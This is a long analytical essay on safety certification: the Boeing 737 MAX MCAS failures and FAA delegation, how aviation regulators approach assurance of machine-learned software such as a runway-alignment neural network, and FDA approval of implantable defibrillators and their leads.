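Boeing denies hiding anything. It says its staff told regulators about MCAS, described it as new, and reported its extension to low speeds many times, and that FAA personnel saw the expanded version in flight tests. JATR's findings are compatible with much of this. The FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but the information was scattered among documents and reached groups that did not work together. Boeing never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed extension. A briefing or test flight can inform the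 people present, but the engineers who judge a system's safety work mainly from its documents. JATR believed fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a special analysis of MCAS, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots move with the control column.

Boeing did much of the approval work itself. US law lets the FAA delegate findings to a manufacturer's own employees through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. The FAA at first kept approval of the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, when it rejected a draft and left Boeing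 to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and JATR held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays closely involved. This seems right, because no regulator could employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. But the FAA has to know which parts are new or dangerous before it can decide which to check itself, and for MCAS it depended on Boeing's descriptions.

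Boeing's delegated staff were poorly placed to make up for this, so their checks were no substitute for independent review. JATR found signs of undue pressure on them, and company procedures required them to try to settle problems internally before involving FAA specialists. In December 2015 one delegated employee asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House committee found that such concerns did not reach the FAA.

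### Why the pilots had not heard of MCAS

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. On the morning of 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers had approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The FAA board that set the training requirements was therefore not fully aware of MCAS. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

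Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later told Congress that manuals should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, without explaining every system. His argument has some merit, since a crew could stop MCAS with the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. But a crew has to recognise the fault before it can choose the procedure, and Indonesian investigators noted that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the ordinary speed trim system.

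### Correct code, wrong requirements

MCAS largely did what its specification required. It received a high angle-of-attack reading and moved the stabilizer by the specified amount at the specified rate. The kind of tests DO-178C requires would have confirmed this. Validation failed despite sound verification because the requirements relied on one vane, allowed repeated activation and assumed that pilots would react unrealistically quickly.

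The word "largely" is necessary because Boeing's requirements contradicted each other. One of its broader design requirements was that MCAS should "not interfere with dive recovery", but the detailed design allowed it to interfere.

The same aircraft also had the other kind of error, in which a product fails to meet its requirement. Boeing had certified, as standard equipment, an alert that tells the crew when the two vanes disagree, but it did not work on most of the fleet. Testing the alert on an ordinary MAX could have shown this.

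After the Lion Air crash, an FAA office reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft report, identified no "noncompliances". According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general also noted that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that limitations in FAA guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Following the certification process therefore did not ensure that the MAX was safe.

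### From the first crash to the grounding

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sends pilots a bulletin that does not mention MCAS |
| 7 November 2018 | An FAA emergency directive requires a procedure for runaway stabilizers, again without mentioning MCAS |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing tells airlines about MCAS |
| December 2018 | The FAA estimates the risk of further crashes |
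| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX, after China, the EU and Canada |
| November 2020 | The FAA allows the redesigned MAX to fly |

The December estimate was 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). If every aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for the whole period, the fleet would log about 650 million hours and have one crash per 42 million hours, which is about 24 times the rate the FAA accepts for a catastrophic failure condition. With fewer flying hours, the rate would be higher.

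Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why this had not grounded the fleet. The FAA has not fully explained why. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the agency declined to discuss the estimate with a National Academies panel that reviewed its risk method. In its defence, the FAA said in FOX Business's *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* that it had issued the emergency directive about a week after the crash.

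When FAA engineers find an unsafe condition, they calculate the risk that will remain until operators install a fix and compare it with an allowable level. This calculation depends less on the total risk over 45 years than on the risk over the next few months. A fleet of 350 aircraft logs about half a million flight hours in six months. At one crash per 42 million hours, the chance of another crash in that time is about one in eighty. An official who trusted the estimate could have thought it reasonable to let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

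The estimate did not deserve that trust. According to DeFazio, it assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. The only direct evidence at the time was the two Lion Air flights, and one of those crews had survived with a third pilot's help. Neither crew had seen the directive, so pilots could be expected to do better afterwards, but nobody had shown that 99 in 100 would succeed. JATR cites an earlier FAA order, issued after a Cypriot airliner crashed in 2005, that 737 crews put on oxygen masks when a particular horn sounded. An inspector later watched an American crew hear the horn and leave their masks off.

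The directive also relied on a procedure that could fail. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew of flight 302 cut power to the stabilizer but then could not move it with the hand wheel. The wheel becomes harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabilizer is out of trim.

JATR recommended that, after a fatal accident, the FAA accept only 10 to 25% of the risk it normally allows while operators wait for a fix. A stricter limit would help, but not much if the risk estimate is too low by a larger factor. It would be safer to ground the aircraft until someone has tested the assumption the estimate most depends on. Before March 2019, that could have meant testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a faulty angle-of-attack vane and all the alarms it sets off.

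### The redesign

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA's summary of the redesign lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated activation as the first two safety issues. The FAA also required simulator training and made operators install new software with a corrected alert for disagreeing vanes.

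This time the FAA used simulators to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, but staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the tests. If so, the company had interfered with evidence on the same assumption that had proved wrong before.

### The 2020 reform act and Boeing's authority in 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires an airliner's maker to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The maker must also report any failure it has judged hazardous or catastrophic, which would seem to cover the ten-second simulator result. Pilots' manuals must describe these systems and explain how to respond when they malfunction.

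The act keeps delegation but limits it. For a critical design feature, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings or the review of a safety assessment until it has itself validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's ODA unit, and managers who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties. If these rules had applied when the MAX was certified, FAA staff would probably have had to examine the four-second assumption themselves.

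Implementation has taken years. Two months after the act passed, the inspector general wrote that "much work remains" on certification guidance and processes, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. In 2024 the FAA issued a rule the act had ordered, which requires aircraft manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing hazards. The same year, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to reduce retaliation against staff, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

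The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. The two MAX versions still awaiting certification, the 737-7 and 737-10, lacked one, so Congress exempted them that month and required other improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data. The FAA has since certified the 737-10, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10*.

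Boeing still has its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025. In July 2026 the FAA also allowed the company to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The agency had taken over this work after the crashes, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA returned the task to Boeing after finding that both groups were reaching similar results. These certificates concern the condition of each finished aircraft, whereas the errors over MCAS arose in approving the design.

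## Machine-learned software in aircraft

Boeing's written requirements for MCAS were wrong, but an engineer who read them could see that the system relied on one angle-of-attack vane. Software that learns from data has no requirements this detailed. To build a program that finds a runway in a picture, engineers collect thousands of pictures, label each with the correct answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in a neural network, called weights, until its answers come close to the labels. The weights determine what the program does, and engineers don't choose them individually.

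Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined a network of this kind for the FAA in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A (design assurance level A) AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The network would help to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, for example if the pilots were incapacitated, as they were on the Cypriot airliner that crashed in 2005. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose from each camera picture, and a flight management system turns these estimates into steering commands. The aircraft system is hypothetical, and the study is not FAA policy. The network does exist, and its training data are publicly available from Stanford University.

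The network's makers kept it very small. They cropped each picture, shrank it to 128 by 256 grey pixels, and then reduced it to an 8-by-16 grid. The resulting 128 numbers pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to the two outputs. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, which gives the network 2,256 weights, plus a few constants.

### Which steps of DO-178C fail

Much of DO-178C still works for machine-learned software. Engineers can analyse the hazards, write plans, keep configuration records and trace the ordinary code that does the network's arithmetic. The difficulty is in deriving low-level requirements from high-level ones. A high-level requirement might be to estimate the aircraft's position to within one metre, but nobody knows how to write the low-level requirements for recognising a runway, which is why engineers use a network. EASA (2026) made the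 same point in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writing that passing requirements down from level to level may not fully describe what a learned system does.

Without low-level requirements, a reviewer cannot trace anything to the weights. Each weight contributes a little to many outputs and has no purpose of its own. The reviewer also cannot use tracing to find functions that nobody asked for. For example, if a hangar stood to the left of the runway in every training picture, the network might have learned to steer by the hangar, and no line of code would reveal it.

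Code coverage also fails, but because it becomes too easy to achieve. The program carries out every multiplication when it processes a single picture, so one test achieves full statement coverage. In a common design, each neuron contains one decision, whether its sum is above zero, and a few dozen pictures would probably make each decision come out both ways. Because each decision has a single condition, MC/DC requires nothing more. Yet 32 neurons can be on or off in up to about four billion combinations, and each combination gives a different formula for the aircraft's position.

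Testers can still write tests from requirements, but each test reveals less about untested cases. A tester who checks ordinary landing software at 300 feet can usually infer how it behaves at 310, because the same written rule covers both heights. But a network that reads one picture correctly may misread the same picture with a slight tilt or some noise.

### What EASA asks for instead

EASA set out its alternative in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper offers guidance to companies that want to apply before binding rules exist, and it warns that current technology may not be able to meet all its objectives.

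The maker first describes the system's task, its users and the conditions in which it will operate. These conditions are the operational domain, a more formal version of the operating envelope than aviation has usually required. The maker then defines a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component alone. If the operational domain is daylight landings on dry, paved runways, the ODD has to cover anything that changes the camera's image, such as the height of the sun, worn paint, vibration or dirt on the lens. If the maker leaves out worn paint at this stage, later steps are unlikely to catch the omission.

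The ODD then determines which data to collect. The data must be complete, covering the whole domain, and representative, reflecting the conditions the system will meet in service. These aims can conflict. If the sun is low and straight ahead in one landing out of a thousand, a representative set of 180,000 pictures contains about 180 such cases, perhaps too few to learn from. Adding more makes the set less representative. One solution is to train on a set with additional difficult cases and test on another that reflects service conditions.

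What EASA calls learning assurance requires the maker to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The maker must also show that the component meets its requirements, generalises (performs adequately on data it was not trained on) and is robust. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance is W-shaped because the maker verifies the model twice, first after training and again on the aircraft's computer, which may store the weights less precisely.

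The maker tests generalisation on pictures kept out of training. Suppose the network's output is within tolerance on all of n independent test pictures. By the same reasoning as for hours of testing without failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the network fails on no more than about 3/n of such pictures. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in ten million would therefore take about 30 million pictures without a failure. Consecutive frames from one landing would not count as independent pictures, because they are nearly identical.

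In service, the system should recognise inputs from outside its ODD and stop relying on the network. Some checks are easy, such as using a clock and a light meter to detect night. Detecting a condition that nobody listed is much harder. EASA therefore also wants the system to record data, to monitor its safety continuously and to help investigators after an accident. It accepts that some of the network's "black box" may remain unexplained, and asks makers to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

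### How much the human does

EASA also classifies systems by how decisions are divided between people and machine. The examples in the last column apply its levels to landing.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supports human perception and analysis | Outlines the runway on the pilot's screen |
| 1B | The system helps the human to decide | Advises the crew to abandon the landing |
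| 2A | The system acts within a fixed division of tasks, under full human oversight | Steers after touchdown until the pilot overrides it |
| 2B | Human and system reassign tasks as they go | Takes over braking when the pilot is busy steering |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Lands while someone monitors from the ground |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Lands with nobody monitoring |

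The 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2, where EASA considers accountability unchanged. Level 3 needs to be considered separately because the system has full authority to act.

Giving a human an override does not necessarily make a function less critical. Paul and colleagues considered their runway system with and without a pilot who could override it, and assigned level A in both cases, since a steering error on the runway could be catastrophic either way. This is a sounder approach than Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond within four seconds. EASA's 2026 paper likewise warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

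### Why frozen models come first

The 2024 guidance applies only to models that are "frozen" when approved, meaning their weights no longer change. If a model kept learning in service, the test results and the approval would soon apply to weights the model no longer had. Two aircraft that started with identical software would also end up with different weights if one flew mainly in Norway and the other in Spain, and learning about snow might make the first one's model worse at something it used to do well.

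Makers can still use experience from service by collecting recordings, retraining the network on the ground, repeating the affected checks and submitting the new version under change control. (US regulators approve some updates to AI medical devices in advance, through predetermined change control plans.) Makers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because they can train the network in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

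### What the runway pictures cover

The runway network's makers trained it on 179,327 pictures and tested it on another 26,396. At one picture per second, that is about 50 hours of training material and just over seven hours of test material. All the pictures came from a flight simulator, in which a single-engine Cessna moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. The makers trained four networks on one condition each and a fifth on all four conditions. The table gives each network's mean squared error on the test pictures, with the two outputs combined.

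| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on mornings had an error about 45 times larger at night. This would have gone unnoticed if the operational design domain (ODD) had left out the time of day. Training on all the conditions helped greatly, but the night error was still four to six times the error in the other conditions. If the outputs are in metres and degrees, an error of 15.7 could mean that the network typically misplaced the aircraft by up to four metres at night, compared with less than two by day.

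These averages don't show how large the error was on the worst picture, which matters most on a runway. Even if all 26,396 answers had been within tolerance, the 3/n rule would support a claim of at most about one failure per 8,800 pictures, and only for pictures like those in the test.

The evidence also does not cover real cameras, other runways, other aircraft, rain or snow. The proposed design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feeding its own network. The simulated pictures all came from a camera on the right wing, so they provide no evidence for the views from the other two positions, on which the design's redundancy depends.

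Paul and colleagues used the network to develop a form of safety argument, not to prove the network safe. The argument is based on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as another route to approval for software that existing standards do not fit. Intent means that the maker has defined the right behaviour, correctness means that the product behaves as defined, and innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues, who had previously tried the approach on a level D function, found it promising but in need of further work.

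### Whether learned software can do the most critical work

One argument for allowing machine-learned software in aircraft is that the network does not have to meet the target of one failure in a billion hours alone, because the rest of the aircraft provides other safeguards. In the runway design, a filter removes unusual pictures, and the flight management system compares three estimates and can combine them with other sensor data. A backup for incapacitated pilots would also be needed very rarely, and the alternative would probably be a crash. Even a network that failed once in a thousand landings could then save lives, provided that reliable conventional software prevented it from taking over at the wrong moment.

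In a joint project with the FAA, the Swiss company Daedalean flight-tested a landing aid based on a neural network, as a backup to GPS and other navigation in small aircraft. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that the system identified both runways it had been trained on and runways that were new to it. This is better evidence of generalisation than a simulator with one runway can provide, but recognising new runways in a set of test flights does not show how often rare failures occur.

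Mathematical proof is another option. Programs such as Marabou can prove properties of neural networks, for instance that no small change in a picture's brightness moves the estimate by more than a metre. To make analysis with Marabou practical, the makers of the runway network had to shrink its pictures, which discarded most of the detail. Nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels are pictures of a runway, so a proof can cover small changes to particular pictures but not everything the camera will meet.

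EASA will initially accept no learned component that contains items at level A or B, because there is little operational experience and no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, in which the data have no labels, it will accept only level D. Designers of ordinary systems can sometimes develop a part to a lower level because an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned component.

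The requirement to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) is another obstacle. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, argue that complete coverage is hard to demonstrate with existing methods when many conditions vary at once. Ten conditions with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, over 50,000 times the number of pictures used to train the runway network.

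EASA's caution seems right for a network whose errors nothing else on board can catch. Testing has not shown that conventional level A software fails at most once in a billion hours either, but that software is approved on the basis of requirements and code that people can read, and decades of service, neither of which learned software has yet. Learned software could reach critical functions sooner where a simple, independent monitor can detect a dangerous output, or as a last resort when the pilots cannot fly. The lifecycle claim faces the same difficulty when a weapon uses a network trained on images to recognise targets, and an enemy also has reason to create conditions missing from the training data.

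### Rules and approvals in 2026

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and responds to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, aimed at AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

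In June 2026 the agency also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit symbols and rules, and level 3 systems, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

Industry is writing a standard to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, first analysed why existing standards could not be relied on, then drafted the new one. It is numbered ED-324/ARP6983 because both bodies will issue it. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. For mid-2027, EUROCAE has scheduled supporting information and a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

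The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for showing that AI is safe, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The Air Current describes seven guiding principles that favour introducing AI in small steps and treating it as a tool rather than a human. The FAA also planned to tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early in development, and to take a direct part in such projects because they are novel, Urban Air Mobility News reports. Both measures address weaknesses that the MAX certification exposed.

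Approvals have been slower than EASA hoped. In October 2024 its AI programme manager said that the framework would allow it to certify a level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In September 2026 EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry was exploring. That month it showed ten AI projects at a conference in Cologne, including a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options and notice uncertainty. According to Ryan, the assistant's maker stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

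## Implantable defibrillators and the approval of medical devices

Unlike a cockpit assistant, which can leave the decision to the pilot, an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) has to act when the patient may already be unconscious. A doctor places this battery-powered device under the skin near the collarbone and threads an insulated wire, called the lead, through a vein into the heart. For years afterwards, the device monitors every heartbeat and, if it detects a rhythm that could kill, delivers a strong electric shock without anyone approving it. People made their judgments earlier, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the design and when a physician set the thresholds for the individual patient.

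The ICD illustrates the lifecycle claim better than most civil machines do, because it gives a person a painful shock without anyone approving it at the time. Unlike a weapon, it protects the person it shocks, who has usually agreed to the implant.

### How the device detects a dangerous rhythm

A resting heart beats roughly 60 to 100 times a minute. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver without pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast but more regular rhythm of the lower chambers, may make the patient collapse, turn into fibrillation, or stop by itself after a few seconds.

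The lead picks up an electrical signal from each beat, and the device measures the interval between signals, which is 0.3 seconds at 200 beats a minute. Treatment can begin only when the heart rate has exceeded a programmed rate for a programmed duration, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. Some devices measure the duration by counting beats. In the ADVANCE III trial, the standard setting required 18 of 24 intervals to be short, and a slower setting required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, those settings take at least 5.4 and 9 seconds.

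The device can also apply discriminators, which test whether a fast rhythm began in the upper chambers, where it is rarely fatal. Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers, usually makes the heartbeat irregular, while ventricular tachycardia is usually regular. If the device still classifies the rhythm as dangerous, it often starts with anti-tachycardia pacing, a burst of weak pulses slightly faster than the heartbeat, which can end ventricular tachycardia painlessly. If pacing fails, the device delivers a shock.

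Treatment is inappropriate when the patient has no dangerous ventricular rhythm. Suppose atrial fibrillation drives a woman's heart to 180 beats a minute as she climbs the stairs. She is awake and in no immediate danger, but her heart rate is above the threshold, and if the discriminators fail, the ICD will treat her. In MADIT II, an early defibrillator trial, rhythms from the upper chambers caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. A broken lead can also cause inappropriate shocks, because the device counts the lead's electrical noise as heartbeats.

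Patients in MADIT II who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. Shocks can injure the heart muscle, but part of the difference may arise because sicker patients have more fast rhythms. Whoever sets the thresholds has to balance two errors. A lower rate or a shorter delay produces more inappropriate shocks, while a higher rate or a longer delay may leave a fatal rhythm untreated for too long.

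### Premarket approval, 510(k) clearance and De Novo

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. Defibrillators are also in class III. Most class I devices need no review before sale.

A class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA). Its maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, which for a new device almost always requires a clinical trial. FDA staff examine the evidence and can refuse approval, so PMA includes an independent review that much of the 737 MAX certification lacked.

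The trials vary in strength. In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients get the device, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers 165 of the main trials behind new high-risk heart devices that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2020. Only 36% of those trials were randomised. Randomisation is sometimes impractical, for example when doctors already believe that withholding an implant would lead to deaths. But without randomisation, nobody can be sure how the same patients would have done with another treatment.

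Most class II devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, often through laboratory tests and a technical comparison without a clinical trial. If people have used one powered wheelchair safely for years, the reasoning goes, a very similar one should also be safe. This works less well when nobody ever tested the predicate in patients, or when the predicate itself reached the market by comparison with a still older device. Small differences can add up over several such comparisons, leaving the latest product quite unlike the first. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended phasing the route out. The FDA kept it, and from 2008 to 2017 it cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and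 approved an average of 31 a year through original PMAs.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law puts it in class III by default, however low its risk. Through De Novo classification, the maker can ask the FDA to place the device in class I or II instead, and the FDA sets any special requirements that devices of this kind must meet. In 2018, for example, Apple obtained De Novo classification for a watch app that records the heart's electrical signal. A device classified this way can then serve as a predicate, so makers of similar watch apps could use the 510(k) route.

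### Intended use, risk and software

Every route depends on the intended use, which the maker states in its application and in the labeling (the instructions, warnings and other information supplied with the device). For an ICD, the labeling describes which patients the device is for, how to program it and which sources of interference to avoid. The labeling defines the device's operating envelope, but it binds doctors less tightly than a flight manual binds pilots, because a doctor may lawfully use an approved device for a purpose outside its labeling. The maker may not promote that use.

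Makers usually analyse hazards under ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. They list what could go wrong, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, reduce the risks, and decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. To reduce inappropriate shocks, they might add a discriminator and test whether it also blocks shocks that patients need. The standard requires makers to keep collecting information after a device is sold and to revise the analysis when it proves wrong.

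This weighing of benefits differs greatly from aviation, where regulators set a fixed limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Defibrillator leads fail far more often. According to *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*, which pools observational studies, about 3 to 4.5% of leads from families that had not been recalled fail within ten years. Doctors accept this rate because many of their patients would be at greater risk without the device.

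IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, covers everything from planning and requirements to testing, maintenance and the handling of known problems. Its grades run from A to C, with C for software whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone. (In aviation, A is the most critical grade.) When assigning the grade, the maker has to assume the software will fail and may count only protections outside it as reducing the risk. This avoids the problem Butler and Finelli described, because nobody has to estimate a tiny failure rate for the program.

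Since February 2026 the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has governed how device makers manage quality. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that many makers already followed. Makers must verify and validate each design, control changes and suppliers, and handle complaints. FDA inspectors can now ask for internal audit reports, which the previous rule had exempted from inspection.

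The European Union has no central agency that approves devices. The maker of a high-risk device applies to a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government and paid by the maker. The maker then puts the CE mark on the product. Under older European rules, devices often reached patients on less clinical evidence than the FDA required. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* examined 27 newly CE-marked devices, of which only six also had premarket approval in the United States. A regulation that has applied since 2021 requires more clinical evidence and closer follow-up.

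### How a trial corrected the thresholds

Doctors long believed that an ICD should treat a fast ventricular rhythm as quickly as possible. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts that they knew short delays and low thresholds caused inappropriate shocks, but thought preventing sudden death required accepting them. An early study, PREPARE, cast doubt on this belief. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that 9% of patients with less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% under earlier practice. But PREPARE was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

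The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested the settings directly. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) describes its design. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients who were receiving a first ICD as a precaution to one of three kinds of programming. An independent panel then judged whether each treatment was appropriate.

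| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before treating 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | no treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait before treating 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait before treating 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate pacing | 104 | 20 | 25 |
| Patients with inappropriate shocks | 31 | 14 | 15 |
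| Patients with appropriate pacing | 111 | 38 | 20 |
| Death rate relative to conventional | 1 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

High-rate programming cut the rate of first inappropriate treatments by 79%, and delayed programming cut it by 76%. Appropriate pacing also fell steeply, which suggests that the conventional devices had been treating many ventricular rhythms that they identified correctly but that would have stopped on their own.

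The result for deaths was more surprising and less certain. Patients with high-rate programming died at less than half the rate of those with conventional programming, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 15% to a 76% reduction. For delayed programming, it ran from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase, so it just included no effect. The trial did not show why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology suggests that unnecessary pacing may be more harmful than doctors had thought, since pacing fell much more than shocks did.

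Fainting was the main risk of waiting longer. First fainting episodes were an estimated 32% more common with high-rate programming. The increase was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extended to almost two and a half times as many. A patient who drives might reasonably care about that uncertainty, although the figures for deaths still favour the new settings.

The conventional devices did what their settings required. As with MCAS, the requirement itself was wrong, in this case because it reflected experts' mistaken belief about how soon to treat. Researchers could discover this because ICDs store the heart's signals around each treatment, so a panel could later identify which treatments had been errors. The researchers also had a comparison group and counted deaths from every cause, not just device failures.

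Practice changed after the trial. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* describes a Japanese registry in which devices had typically begun treating ventricular tachycardia at 150 to 170 beats a minute. After MADIT-RIT, the recommended settings were to wait 60 seconds before treating rates from 170, or only to monitor the rhythm. But a trial result is not binding in the way an airworthiness directive is. Many more patients already had an ICD with older settings than received a new one each year, and those patients depended on a doctor to reprogram their devices.

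### Supplements and the Sprint Fidelis lead

Changing a threshold takes a few minutes at a clinic and requires no new approval. A maker that changes the design of a class III device usually files a supplement to the original PMA, unless a predetermined change control plan already covers the change. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, counted 10,776 supplements to 373 devices that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019.

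| Type of supplement | Typical use | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New uses, some major design changes | 132 | 1.2% |
| 180-day | Major design or labeling changes | 1,801 | 16.7% |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 1,239 | 11.5% |
| Special | Labeling changes that improve safety | 354 | 3.3% |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing changes | 7,250 | 67.3% |

Only panel-track supplements require clinical data. As in aviation change control, the evidence required for a change depends on how the maker and the authority classify it. Makers submitted 61% of design changes through the real-time route, which is for minor changes.

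Changes to a device accumulate after its original approval. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, examined pacemakers, defibrillators and related implants from 1979 to 2012. The FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. More than a third of the supplements changed the device's design. Among 64 recent 180-day supplements, which often involve significant design changes, only 15 included new clinical data. A doctor might therefore reasonably have assumed that someone had tested a new model in patients when no one had.

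Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, which went on the US market in September 2004, shows how device approval can go wrong. The lead was about 2.2 millimetres across. A thinner lead is easier to implant and less likely to block a vein, but it still has to bend with every heartbeat for years. The FDA approved the lead through a 180-day supplement to an approval from the 1990s. The cardiologist William Maisel told a Senate committee that the FDA did this without any clinical data from humans. His testimony, *Protecting Patients from Defective Medical Devices* (Maisel, 2009), argued for a law that would let patients sue manufacturers, but the history of the approval is not in dispute.

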